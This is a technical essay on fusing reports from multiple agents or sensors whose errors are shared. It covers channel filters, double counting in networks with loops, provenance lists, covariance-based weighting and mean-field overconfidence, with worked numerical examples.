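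If B passed on everything it knows, A would get its own observation back. Engineers who combine data from sensor networks solved this problem with the channel filter, which *Decentralised Data Fusion* (Makarenko, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) traces back to *Data Fusion in Decentralized Sensor Networks* (Grime and Durrant-Whyte, 1994). Grime and Durrant-Whyte ran their algorithm on an industrial process-control rig with more than 150 sensors and 30 processors. The algorithm gives the same result as a centralised system, even though no processor acted as a centre or stored the layout of the whole network.

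The method follows from Bayes' rule. Let Zᵢ and Zⱼ be the sets of observations behind two agents' beliefs. If observations are independent given the state, then

log p(x | all observations in either set) = log p(x | Zᵢ) + log p(x | Zⱼ) − log p(x | observations in both sets) + constant

The last belief is the information the agents have in common, and subtracting it ensures that they count this information only once. For Gaussian beliefs, the agents add and subtract both the precisions and the means multiplied by their precisions.

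The difficulty is to know what two agents have in common. The channel filter keeps a record, for each link, of what the agents at its two ends both know as a result of their exchanges. On the line A–B–C, with both records starting at zero, it works like this:

1. A sends its belief, with precision 1, to B. The record on that link is 0, so B adds 1 and reaches 3. The record becomes 1.
2. C sends its belief, with precision 4, to B. That record is also 0, so B adds 4 and reaches 7. The record becomes 4.
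3. B sends its belief of 7 to A. A subtracts the record of 1, adds the remaining 6 to its own 1 and reaches 7. The record becomes 7.
4. B sends its belief of 7 to C. C subtracts the record of 4, adds the remaining 3 to its own 4 and reaches 7. The record becomes 7.

All three now have the correct precision. If B sends its belief again, its neighbours subtract 7 from 7 and learn nothing, as they should.

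This works on any tree, meaning a network without loops. Cutting any link in a tree splits it into two parts. Evidence from one part can reach the other only across that link, so the link's record includes everything the agents at its two ends have in common. If all the agents begin with the same informative prior, they have that in common too, and each record must start from the prior instead of from zero. Makarenko and colleagues warn that the shared prior can otherwise cause serious overconfidence, especially when there are few observations.

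The channel filter needs little communication or memory. Each message still takes nine numbers in three dimensions, however large the network, and an agent stores another nine for each neighbour. When a link comes back after an outage, a single message carries all the information that accumulated in the meantime.

A single lost message can make B subtract the wrong amount. Suppose B's message in step 3 never reaches A, but B has already raised its record to 7. When B next hears from A, whose precision is still 1, B subtracts 7 instead of 1 and loses 6 units of precision that it should have kept. If B instead waits for an acknowledgement before raising its record, and the acknowledgement is lost, B's record stays at 1 while A's precision has reached 7, so B counts 6 units twice. Agents can avoid both errors if they include in every message the sequence number of the last message they received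 over that link, and keep their recent records long enough to look up the matching one.

The channel filter needs stronger conditions when the hidden state changes over time. Two readings of yesterday's river level may have independent errors, but they share an error when used to estimate today's level, because neither reflects the overnight change. *Conservative Filtering for Heterogeneous Decentralized Data Fusion in Dynamic Robotic Systems* (2022) lists the filter's requirements in this case: a network without loops, messages at every time step and without delay, agents that process incoming messages one after another, and linear models with Gaussian noise. With nonlinear models, the two agents on a link make their approximations around different estimates, and *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022) points out that their copies of the record may then disagree.

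Even under ideal conditions, the channel filter corrects only for evidence that travels twice, so it does nothing about a slipped gauge.

### What goes wrong in a loop

Adding a link between A and C connects the three agents in a triangle. They start from the same observations as before, with precisions 1, 2 and 4, and follow the same procedure.

| Message | Record on the link | Precision the receiver adds | Receiver's new precision |
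|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 | B: 3 |
| A to C | 0 | 1 | C: 5 |
| B to C | 0 | 3 | C: 8 |
| C to A | 1 | 7 | A: 8 |
| A to B | 1 | 7 | B: 10 |
| B to C | 3 | 7 | C: 15 |

The first error comes in the third row. B and C both have A's observation, but each got it directly from A, so the record on the link between B and C is still zero. C therefore counts A's observation twice and reaches a precision of 8, although all the evidence adds up to only 7. The surplus then circulates, and each further lap adds another 7 to every agent's precision without any new observations. After ten more laps, C would have a precision of 85. Durrant-Whyte compares this to how rumours spread among people.

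C cannot solve the problem by keeping better records of its own links, because its two neighbours may share a source several steps away that their messages do not reveal. Durrant-Whyte says that, in general, two agents in a network with loops cannot work out what information they share from local information alone.

One remedy is to stop using some of the links. If A and C agree not to communicate directly, the triangle becomes the line again and the channel filter is exact. Agents can choose which links to leave idle with an algorithm like those internet routers use to find short paths. Makarenko and colleagues simulated 200 sensing platforms that chose their links this way to form a tree, then tracked a target with a message-passing algorithm that matches the channel filter when the target stands still. After 100 rounds the platforms stopped observing, and over the next 20 rounds their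 separate beliefs came to match the estimate a central computer would have made. When the platforms sent messages only every fifth round, information spread more slowly but the method still worked.

In a tree, information takes longer to arrive because it passes through more agents, and a single broken link cuts the group in two. An idle link can then take over, but the two agents it connects already share much of what reached them by the old route. If they start the new link's record at zero, they will count all of that again. Makarenko and colleagues confined their results to networks whose layout does not change. For networks that change all the time, Durrant-Whyte suggests covariance intersection, which does not try to find the overlap and instead produces wider estimates to avoid overconfidence.

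### Sending evidence roots with a report

The other way to deal with loops is to label the evidence. An agent can attach to each belief a list of its evidence roots, the original observations or documents on which it is based. In the triangle, B would send C its belief with the list {A, B}. C's own list is {A, C}, so it sees that both include A, subtracts the precision of 1 that it got from A earlier, and reaches the correct 7. Makarenko and colleagues describe an established algorithm, the Information Graph, that sends such lists, which engineers call pedigrees. It works for any pattern of links, but they do not consider it suitable for large systems because the lists get too long.

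A list of names is sometimes not enough. Suppose a fourth agent, D, hears only from B, whose belief has precision 3 and roots {A, B}, and from C, whose belief has precision 5 and roots {A, C}. D sees that A is on both lists but cannot subtract the duplicate because it does not know how much A contributed. If D adds the two beliefs, it gets 8, which counts A twice. If it keeps only C's, it gets 5, which leaves out B's observation. To get the correct total of 7, D needs A's likelihood separately. Full correction therefore requires agents to send each root's own nine numbers along with its name.

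The lists grow because an agent that merges two beliefs has to keep every root that appears in either. If each agent starts with one root and agents keep merging beliefs with different roots, the lists double in length with each merge until every list contains every root. Each new observation then adds one root to every list. Ten agents that each make an observation every minute will have 600 roots after an hour. The table counts an identifier as one number.

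| What an agent sends about a three-dimensional state | Numbers per message | After that hour |
|---|---|---|
| Its posterior | 9 | 9 |
| The likelihood of its newest reading | 9 | 9 |
| Its belief, with a channel filter on the link | 9 | 9 |
| Its belief and a list of r roots | 9 + r | 609 |
| Every root with its own likelihood | 10r | 6,000 |
| One running total for each of n observers | 10n | 100 |

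The last row is a compromise that works whenever the hidden state stays fixed. Each observer adds up the likelihoods of its own readings and attaches the number of readings so far. Every agent passes on the latest total it has from each observer, and a receiver that gets a newer total replaces the old one instead of adding to it. The same total can therefore arrive by several routes without being counted twice, and loops and lost or repeated messages do no harm. The size of a message depends on the number of observers, not on how long they have been observing. This is easily manageable for ten agents, but with 200 each message contains 2,000 numbers, and a builder may well prefer a tree, which needs only nine numbers a message.

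A belief about many quantities takes many numbers to send, but neighbours often need only part of it. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes robots that exchange beliefs only about the variables they have in common. A robot tracking 30 quantities can send a neighbour the nine numbers for the one position they both track, instead of the 495 for its whole belief. The paper assumes that each robot's other variables are independent of its neighbour's once the common variables are known.

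Root lists help only if every agent that passes them on preserves them. An agent that presents a summary of what it has heard as a new observation hides the overlap, perhaps unintentionally. A deceptive sender can also invent roots. The choice of what to list matters too. If the four river readers each list only their own reading, their roots all differ and the receiver sees no overlap. If they also list the gauge, the receiver can see that they share it, but still has to find out how large the gauge's error is.

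### When the evidence has to stay private

Agents sometimes can't share their raw evidence. A hospital may have to keep patients' records private, and a newspaper may have promised a source anonymity. Exact pooling is often still possible, because the receiver needs only the likelihood. According to *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, a receiving robot needs neither the sender's data nor a model of its sensors.

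But a likelihood may give away more than the sender intends. The mean of a Gaussian likelihood from a single reading is the reading itself. In the search task of Çatal and colleagues, the message reveals the sender's position to everyone. A posterior hides the newest observation better because it combines that observation with everything else the sender believes, but this also causes the double counting. There is therefore a trade-off between privacy and accurate pooling. A sender can ease it by adding up the likelihoods of many readings and sending only the total, which conceals the individual readings but means the other agents get the information later.

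Another problem with root lists is that they show who learned what from whom. It helps if the observer gives each reading a random identifier that everyone passes on unchanged, because a receiver can then recognise the same root in two lists without knowing what it is. This fails when two agents independently read the same document, because each gives it a different identifier. Computing the identifier from the document's text would make the two match, but an outsider who suspects which document it was could then compute the identifier and check. For something like a river level, with perhaps a hundred possible values, the outsider can try them all. Including a secret key known only to the group in the calculation prevents this, as long as nobody in the group leaks the key.

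A sender may also add random noise to its reading. It should then send everyone the same noisy version, with a precision that accounts for the noise. If it adds fresh noise for each recipient, two recipients who pass their versions on to a third agent appear to have different reports, although both contain the original reading error. If the reading error and the noise each have variance 1, the third agent is in the same position as someone who hears from two readers of the slipped gauge. Fresh noise also protects the sender less, because recipients can compare their versions and average it away.

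## Pooling reports whose shared error is known

Senders cannot remove the slipped gauge's error by changing their messages. A receiver can still pool their reports correctly if it knows which senders share the gauge and the variance of the gauge's slip. It does not need to know how far the gauge has slipped today. The receiver can use this knowledge in two ways, which give the same answer when the errors are Gaussian.

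### A covariance matrix in place of separate precisions

The independence rule describes the errors of n senders with n precisions. A full description also includes how the errors vary together, which takes a covariance matrix C with one row and one column per sender. Cᵢᵢ is the variance of sender i's error. For two different senders i and j, Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of their errors, which equals the correlation times the two standard deviations and is zero if the errors are independent.

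With Gaussian errors, Bayes' rule then gives formulas of the same shape as before, with a weight w in place of each sender's precision:

π = π₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ

posterior mean = (π₀m₀ + w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / π

The receiver finds the weights by solving n equations, one for each sender i:

Cᵢ₁w₁ + Cᵢ₂w₂ + … + Cᵢₙwₙ = 1

If every covariance is zero, each equation has a single term and each weight is simply the sender's own precision.

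Let s be the variance of the error that the gauge readers share and v the variance of each reader's private error. Each report then has error variance s + v, and any two reports have covariance s. The readers' equations are all alike, so their weights are equal:

(s + v)w + (n − 1)sw = 1, and therefore w = 1/(v + ns)

With four readers and both variances equal to 1, the weight is 1/5, which is where the 0.2 in the earlier example came from. Adding up the n weights gives

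precision of n reports = n/(v + ns) = 1/(s + v/n)

The last denominator is the error variance of the average report. Adding readers shrinks the private part, v/n, but does not change s, so the precision cannot exceed 1/s. In the river example this limit is 1, the same precision as two independent reports pooled together, and a 33rd reader would add only 0.0009 to the precision.

A fifth sender with its own gauge has zero covariance with the other four, so its equation is 2w = 1 and the other four weights don't change. When senders fall into separate groups like this, the receiver can work out each group's precision and add the results. Sixteen reports from one gauge have a total precision of 0.94. If the same sixteen readers were spread evenly over four gauges, the total would be 3.2, and if each reader had a separate gauge, it would be 8.

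### The shared error as a hidden variable

An active inference agent can get the same result by adding the gauge's slip, b, to its generative model as a second hidden variable. Each report is then the sum of x, b and a private error, and the agent's prior for b has mean zero and variance s. Once x and b are fixed, the reports vary only through their private errors, so they are independent and the agent can treat each one as a separate channel.

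The two methods agree because the agent doesn't know b. For a fixed river level, each report varies with the slip and the private error, so its variance, the diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, is s + v. Two reports vary together only through the slip, so their covariance, the off-diagonal entry, is s.

Suppose the four reports average 1.8, as before. The agent attributes 0.8 to the river, 0.8 to the slip and 0.2 to the readers' private errors. If a fifth sender with its own gauge reports 0, the agent lowers its estimate of the river from 0.80 to 0.63 and raises its estimate of the slip from 0.80 to 0.94. The covariance method gives the same estimate of the river but doesn't estimate the slip. An estimate of the slip would be useful tomorrow if the gauge stays where it is.

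A builder who adds the hidden variable must also set each channel's precision to the private precision, 1/v, which is 1 in this example. If the builder leaves it at 0.5, the agent counts the slip both in b and in every channel, and with four reports it states a variance of 0.60 instead of 0.56. The agent must also track how its beliefs about x and b are related, which adds computation.

The hidden-variable method is more flexible because it represents the reason for the dependence. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give the example of a patient who hears the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results, had similar training or talked to each other. All three would make their diagnoses correlate, but each needs a different model. The models also make different predictions when something changes. For example, if the hospital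 repeats the test for one of the doctors, they no longer share a test result but their training is still similar.

When senders share the same reliability, their agreement can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent senders. Pilditch and colleagues trace this result to earlier work by Bovens and Hartmann on measuring devices. Suppose a flood alarm has a 10% chance of working. A working alarm rings if and only if there is a flood, and a broken one rings at random in 20% of tests. If one alarm rings in two tests, the odds of a flood go up by a factor of 3.8, but if two separate alarms ring once each, the odds go up by a factor of only 2.4. The single alarm does better because its second ring is also evidence that it works. If alarms had a 50% chance of working, two separate alarms would give stronger evidence, raising the odds by a factor of 36, compared with 26 for one alarm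 ringing twice.

### The effective number of reports

A convenient way to express the loss from a shared error is to ask how many independent reports would have the same precision. The correlation between two readers' errors is ρ = s/(s + v), the shared fraction of each report's error variance. Dividing the precision of n reports by the precision of one gives

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

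Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision tend to be "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit them with this formula for the case where every pair of experts has the same correlation.

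| Error correlation | 4 reports are worth | 32 reports are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Pooled reports can be at most 1/ρ times as precise as a single report, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A small correlation does little harm when the receiver has four reports, but with 32 reports, a correlation of only 0.1 removes three quarters of the precision they would have if they were independent. Misjudging the correlation also matters more as the number of senders grows. A receiver that assumes a correlation of 0.1 when it is actually 0.3 overstates the pooled precision by a factor of about 1.5 with four reports and 2.5 with 32.

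The formula uses the correlation between errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between reports. Broomell and Budescu quote correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If the medical figures were correlations between errors, any number of doctors would count as at most about 1.3 independent ones. But their own model describes the correlation between experts' estimates, which may arise partly because the experts are tracking the same truth. The reports of river readers with separate, sound gauges correlate at 0.5 for this reason, and a receiver that used that figure in the formula would count four readers as 1.6 independent ones.

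Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives the same discount for AI agents that each extract a figure from the same document. The agents share the document's error, as the earlier reports shared the slipped gauge's, but their extraction errors are private. Bara notes that survey statisticians already use this divisor, which they call the design effect, and that the divisor is exact only for Gaussian errors with equal variances and equal correlations.

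There is a ceiling even without those assumptions. If agents produce their reports from a document alone, the reports together cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the document does. Bara notes, however, that a language model also has what it learned in training. A model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it from memory, and the paraphrase can then add evidence. Relying on this would be risky because other agents built on the same model have the same memory.

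### Agents that misread a source in the same way

So far, the readers' private errors have been independent. Agents built on the same language model may instead misread a document in the same way, for instance by making the same slip in a percentage calculation. Bara allows for this by giving the extraction errors a correlation γ, which moves a fraction γ of the private variance into the shared part:

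precision of n reports = 1/(s + γv + (1 − γ)v/n)

The ceiling falls from 1/s to 1/(s + γv). The correlation γ can be large. When Bara had one small language model read the same documents repeatedly, the estimate was 0.72.

Suppose the four river readers are software agents that read photographs of the gauge, and their reading errors have a correlation of 0.7. Their total precision is then 0.56 instead of 0.80, while a single agent has 0.50. The ceiling is 0.59, so adding more agents of this kind is almost pointless. If the builder is free to change two of the four agents, the formula shows what to change, assuming that different models misread independently:

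| Arrangement of the four agents | Total precision |
|---|---|
| One gauge, one model | 0.56 |
| One gauge, two agents on each of two models | 0.70 |
| Two gauges, two agents on each, one model | 0.78 |
| Two gauges, with a different model for each | 1.08 |

A provenance record that lists only the gauge or the document won't reveal this second kind of shared error. The receiver also needs to know which model produced each report.

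### Why counting each source once is also wrong

A simpler remedy for double counting is to count each source once, however many reports descend from it. This is correct if the reports are exact copies. But each noisy re-reading of a source adds information, because averaging the readings reduces their errors. If the receiver in the river example keeps only one of the four gauge reports, its posterior variance is 0.67 when it could have been 0.56.

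Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate exactly how much re-readings add when the state is yes or no. A source holds the correct answer with probability a. Each report repeats the source's answer but flips it with probability e, independently of the other reports. The receiver knows a and e but not what the source holds, so it adds up the two possibilities. For three reports that all say "yes":

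p(three yeses | yes) = a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³

p(three yeses | no) = (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³

The source's answer is a hidden variable here, like the gauge's slip. Shao and colleagues hold the reliability of a single report at 65% and vary the dependence, defined as the correlation between two reports being correct. With a dependence of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. The two probabilities are then 0.387 and 0.135, so three yeses multiply the odds by 2.87, while one report multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. On the log-odds scale, where independent reports add, the three count as much as 1.70 independent reports.

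| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three reports are worth | Probability of "yes", from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 65% |

The Gaussian formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle rows, which is 10% and 7% too high, and the gap widens with more reports. At a dependence of 0.3, the source is right only 74.9% of the time. Unlimited re-readings would reveal what the source holds, but they would be worth at most 1.77 independent reports, while the Gaussian formula allows up to 3.33. A builder whose agents send yes/no reports should therefore use the exact likelihood, which is simple enough to compute for a single source.

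If a source's three reports split two to one, they count as exactly one report for the majority side at any dependence below 1. (At 1, the reports are copies and cannot split.) For two yeses and a no, the probabilities of the reports under the two possible answers share a factor of e(1 − e), which comes from one "yes" and the "no". This factor cancels, leaving the likelihood of a single "yes". Dependence therefore affects the weight of the three reports only when they all agree.

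Counting each source once can produce larger errors than ignoring the dependence. Shao and colleagues compared several rules on cases with two sources and three reports from each. The figures below are the mean squared difference between the probability a rule gives and the correct probability.

| Dependence | Count all six as independent | Keep each source's first report | Count each source's majority once |
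|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

At a dependence of 0.3, keeping only the first report from each source gives more than twice the error of treating all six as independent. The majority rule does much better because it uses all the reports to work out what each source holds, even though it then gives a source whose reports agree the weight of only one report. It seems reasonable for a receiver that can tell which reports share a source but has only a rough idea of how dependent they are. Shao and colleagues also tried a fixed discount that gives each report a fifth of its normal weight. Three agreeing reports then count as 0.6 of a report, which is too little even when they are copies.

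### When the best weight is negative

In the river example, the slip adds the same amount to every reader's report. If a shared error affects some senders more than others, correct pooling can require a negative weight. Suppose two forecasters predict tomorrow's river level. The first has an error standard deviation of 2 and the second has 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. The variances are 4 and 1, and the covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6, so the equations for the weights are

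4w₁ + 1.6w₂ = 1

1.6w₁ + w₂ = 1

The solution is w₁ = −0.42 and w₂ = 1.67. The total precision is 1.25, so without a prior the pooled variance is 0.8. The first forecaster's share of the total weight is −1/3 and the second's is 4/3. If the first predicts 13 and the second 10, the pooled estimate is 9, which is lower than both forecasts.

This makes sense if both forecasters rely on the same rainfall forecast and the first one's model reacts to it twice as strongly. When the first forecaster is well above the second, the rainfall forecast was probably too high, and the second has probably overshot as well, though by less. The receiver can therefore use the first, noisier report to estimate the shared error. With these numbers, the second forecaster's expected error is a third of the gap between the two reports. The gap is 3, so the receiver subtracts 1 from the second forecast.

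The noisier sender's weight is zero when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 0.5, and negative when the correlation is higher. The weight is zero, for example, if the second forecaster has already seen the first one's prediction and pooled it correctly with its own independent evidence. The receiver then gains nothing from hearing the first forecaster directly.

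These weights work well only if the assumed correlation is accurate. If the true correlation is zero, weights of −1/3 and 4/3 give a variance of 4/9 + 16/9, or about 2.2, while the receiver still states 0.8. The receiver would have done better using the second forecaster's report alone. The table shows the actual variance for several true correlations.

| True correlation | Best possible weights | Weights −1/3 and 4/3 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8, which assume independence | Second forecaster alone |
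|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.22 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 1.00 |

In this example, wrongly assuming a correlation of 0.8 adds more error than wrongly assuming independence. The negative weight is more accurate than using the second forecaster's report alone only if the true correlation is above 0.69. A receiver that must estimate the correlation from a short record often can't tell whether it is above that value.

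The problem is worse when the senders are similar. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, found that negative weights emerge when a forecaster combines highly correlated forecasts with similar variances, and that the estimated weights then vary widely. They vary because the formula is sensitive to small changes in the correlation. With standard deviations of 1.1 and 1, the noisier sender's share of the weight is +0.04 if the correlation is 0.90, −0.38 if it is 0.95 and −0.88 if it is 0.97. Few receivers could estimate a correlation accurately enough to choose between these weights. According to Radchenko and colleagues, the usual practice is to set negative weights to zero, which has merits but is not optimal.

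A freely estimated covariance matrix can produce a negative weight by chance. The hidden-variable method offers some protection against this. If the builder specifies that the shared error enters every report at the same strength, as with the slipped gauge, the covariance of two reports can never exceed either one's variance, and no weight can be negative. The builder would need a specific reason, such as knowing how the two forecasting models use rainfall, to let one sender react more strongly than another to the shared error.

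### Errors that offset one another

Shared errors can also push reports in opposite directions. Suppose two people carry wind meters along a windy road, one walking with the wind and the other against it. Their walking speed makes one reading too low and the other too high by the same amount, so averaging them removes this error. If the unknown walking speed and each meter's private error both contribute a variance of 1, the errors in the two readings have a correlation of −0.5. The effective number is then 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, so the average of the two reports is as precise as the average of four independent ones.

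Four reports with an error correlation of −0.2 between every pair are worth 4/(1 − 3 × 0.2), or 10 independent reports. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) describes m dependent experts as worth k independent ones, with k no greater than m, but under this formula k exceeds m when the correlation is negative. The correlation among n senders can't go below −1/(n − 1), since the variance of their average would otherwise be negative. With four senders the limit is −1/3, where their errors cancel completely in the average.

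A receiver should be reluctant to assume a negative correlation. If it counts four reports as ten and their errors are in fact independent, it overstates their precision by a factor of 2.5. If the true correlation is +0.3, the factor is 4.75. With the wind meters, the receiver knows why the errors offset one another and can check which way each person is walking.

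## What it costs to compute with shared errors

Adding the gauge's slip to the generative model gives the correct pooled belief only if the agent then computes the posterior exactly. Active inference agents usually don't. To save computation, they consider only beliefs that treat the hidden variables as unrelated, which in the river example means

q(x, b) = q(x) · q(b)

Friston and colleagues split the hidden states into factors, such as where an object is and what it is, and give the agent a separate belief about each. Physicists and statisticians call this the mean-field approximation.

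The approximation does little harm when the observations leave the factors nearly unrelated. In the search task of Çatal and colleagues, for example, the two factors are the agent's location and the object's. The agent senses its location with 99% reliability, so little uncertainty about it remains to correlate with the object's location. A slipped gauge is different because its readings depend only on the sum of the river level and the slip. If the river is higher than the agent thought, the slip must be smaller, and a product of two separate beliefs can't represent this dependence.

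### The right model with the wrong confidence

Suppose 32 readers send reports with an average of r̄. The prior variances of the river level and the slip are both 1, as is the variance of each private error. The log posterior is then

−½x² − ½b² − ½ · 32(r̄ − x − b)² + constant

and its squared terms add up to −½(33x² + 64xb + 33b²). The coefficients form the precision matrix:

| | River level x | Slip b |
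|---|---|---|
| River level x | 33 | 32 |
| Slip b | 32 | 33 |

Inverting this matrix gives the river level a variance of 33/(33² − 32²) = 33/65, or 0.51. The standard deviation is 0.71, as it should be.

The factorised agent chooses a variance u for the river level and w for the slip. The part of the free energy that depends on them is

½(33u − log u) + ½(33w − log w)

The 32s are missing because x and b are uncorrelated in a product, so their cross term does not affect the variances. The minimum is at u = 1/33, a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with 0.24 under the independence rule. The agent with the correct model is therefore more overconfident than one that leaves out the slip.

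| Reports | Correct variance | Independence rule | Factorised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The variance of 1/33 would be correct if the agent knew exactly how far the gauge had slipped. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved the general result for Gaussian posteriors. The best factorised approximation has the correct mean, and each of its variances is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix. These variances are never too large, and if any variables are correlated, at least one is too small.

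The factorised agent estimates the river's level better than the independence rule because its mean is correct. With 32 reports, its mean squared error is 0.51, compared with 0.92 for the independence rule. But the two are about equally overconfident. The factorised agent's 95% intervals would contain the true level 37% of the time, and the independence rule's 38%.

It may also take a long time to reach the correct mean. A common procedure updates one factor at a time while holding the other's mean fixed. If the 32 reports average 1.8 and the agent starts with a slip of zero, its first update puts the river at 1.75, when the correct estimate is 0.89. Each further round closes only 6% of the remaining gap, so the agent needs about 37 rounds to reduce the gap tenfold. If it stops after a few rounds, it is overconfident in an estimate that is still far from correct.

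Predicting more reports from the same gauge would not expose the factorised agent's overconfidence. *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) proposes a measure that divides the approximate variance by the exact one for every weighted sum of the hidden variables and takes the lowest ratio. Here the lowest ratio is 1/33, for the difference between river level and slip. But the next report depends on their sum, whose variance the agent overstates. It predicts the next report with a variance of 1.06 instead of the correct 1.03, so it would seem slightly cautious.

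The approximation can lead an agent to reject the correct model. Friston and colleagues also use free energy to choose between model structures, and factorising adds a penalty to the free energy of any model whose hidden variables are correlated in the posterior. With four gauge readers, the penalty is ½ log(25/9), or 0.51 nats. If the river level and the slip are new each day, the reports favour the shared-error model over the independence model by an average of only 0.34 nats a day. The independence model has a single hidden variable and therefore no penalty, so the agent would come to prefer it, and more days of data would strengthen that preference. In this example, that happens with any number of readers up to eight.

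### Keeping the state and the shared error together

The direct fix is to give the agent one joint belief about the river level and the slip. The beliefs it can choose from then include the exact posterior, so minimising free energy finds it. For two Gaussian variables, this takes only one more number, their covariance. Other hidden variables can keep separate factors if they are nearly unrelated to these two.

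A builder can also change the hidden variables by replacing b with t = x + b, the level that the gauge shows. The model is the same, but the agent now holds separate beliefs about the river level and the gauge's level. With 32 reports, the precision matrix has diagonal entries of 2 and 33 and an off-diagonal entry of −1. The factorised variance of the river level is 1/2, very close to the correct 0.51, and each round of updates reduces the remaining error in the mean by a factor of 66. This works because the reports determine t almost completely, leaving little uncertainty about it to correlate with x. With a single report, the factorised variance is still 0.50 but the correct value is 0.67, so a joint belief is safer.

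The same choice helps agents that use belief propagation, an algorithm in which the parts of a model pass messages to one another. Belief propagation is exact if the model's graph has no loops. A model with x and b has loops because every report connects to both variables, but in a model with x and t the reports connect only to t, so the graph is a tree. In *Neuronal message passing using Mean-field, Bethe, and Marginal approximations*, Parr, Markovic and colleagues (2019) compared belief propagation with variational message passing, which makes the mean-field approximation, and found the latter overconfident. In the neural circuits they propose, belief propagation needs twice as many populations of neurons as variational message passing.

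Yes/no reports have the same problem, and the same correction fixes it. In an earlier example based on the model of Shao and colleagues, a source was right with probability 0.749, and each report flipped the source's answer with probability 0.199. The table compares the result of three yes reports with that of the 32 river reports.

| How the agent computes its belief | River: standard deviation | Three yeses: probability of "yes" |
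|---|---|---|
| Exactly, with one joint belief | 0.71 | 74% |
| Independence rule | 0.24 | 86% |
| Separate beliefs about the truth and the source's error | 0.17 | 98% |
| Separate beliefs about the truth and what the source shows | 0.71 | 75% |

In the yes/no case, the third method has a second solution. If the agent starts out convinced the source is wrong, it ends up giving "yes" a probability of 2%.

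### How the cost grows with the number of senders

A general covariance matrix for n senders has n(n + 1)/2 different entries, and inverting it takes on the order of n³ operations. If the errors come from a few shared sources, the receiver can avoid building that matrix. With k shared errors, the receiver needs only a precision matrix for the river level and those errors, which has k + 1 rows and columns. The receiver starts with their prior precisions on the diagonal and adds each report's contribution. In the gauge example, every report adds 1 to all four entries, so 32 reports produced the matrix of 33s and 32s.

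Mathematicians call this a low-rank shortcut because the shared part of the large covariance matrix has rank k, meaning that k patterns of error account for all of it. Adding the reports takes about n(k + 1)² operations, and solving the small matrix takes about (k + 1)³. The last column of the table assumes five shared errors.

| Senders | Entries in a general covariance matrix | Operations to invert it | Operations with the shortcut |
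|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 528 | 33,000 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 8 million | 7,400 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 1 trillion | 360,000 |

An ordinary computer can do 8 million operations in a fraction of a second, so computing time is little reason to assume independence among a few hundred senders. Supplying the 20,100 variances and covariances for 200 senders is harder. If those senders read five gauges, the builder needs only 405 items: a private variance for each sender, an error variance for each gauge, and a list of which gauge each sender reads.

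The shortcut also helps when a sender is absent. A receiver that stores weights must then recalculate them, but one that uses the small matrix leaves out the missing report's contribution.

In discrete models, the amount of computation can grow much faster. Friston and colleagues give each observation channel a table with a probability for every combination of the hidden states that affect it. In the search task of Çatal and colleagues, the table for seeing the object has 2N² entries for N places, because it covers two outcomes, N positions of the agent and N positions of the object. Adding a fault that the searchers' sensors may share doubles the table, because the fault is either present or absent.

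The agent's joint belief grows in the same way. If the river level has 100 possible values and a gauge's slip has 10, the agent needs a table of 1,000 probabilities. With six gauges, each with its own slip, the table has 100 million.

The agent often doesn't need the whole table. If each report comes from a single gauge and the gauges slip independently, the agent can sum over each gauge's ten possible slips separately, then multiply the six sums, for each possible river level. This is exact and takes 100 × 6 × 10 = 6,000 terms. But if some senders average the readings of two gauges, the agent must sum over both slips together, which takes 100 terms per river level for that pair instead of 20. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how many sources are linked through common senders.

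### When nobody knows the grouping

All these counts are for a receiver that knows which senders share a source. Otherwise, the receiver may have to consider every way of dividing the senders into groups. Four senders can be grouped in 15 ways: all separate (one way), one pair (six ways), two pairs (three ways), a group of three (four ways) or all together (one way).

| Senders | Possible groupings | Time at a million groupings a second |
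|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.00002 seconds |
| 10 | 115,975 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 5 × 10¹³ | 1.6 years |
| 30 | 8 × 10²³ | 27 billion years |

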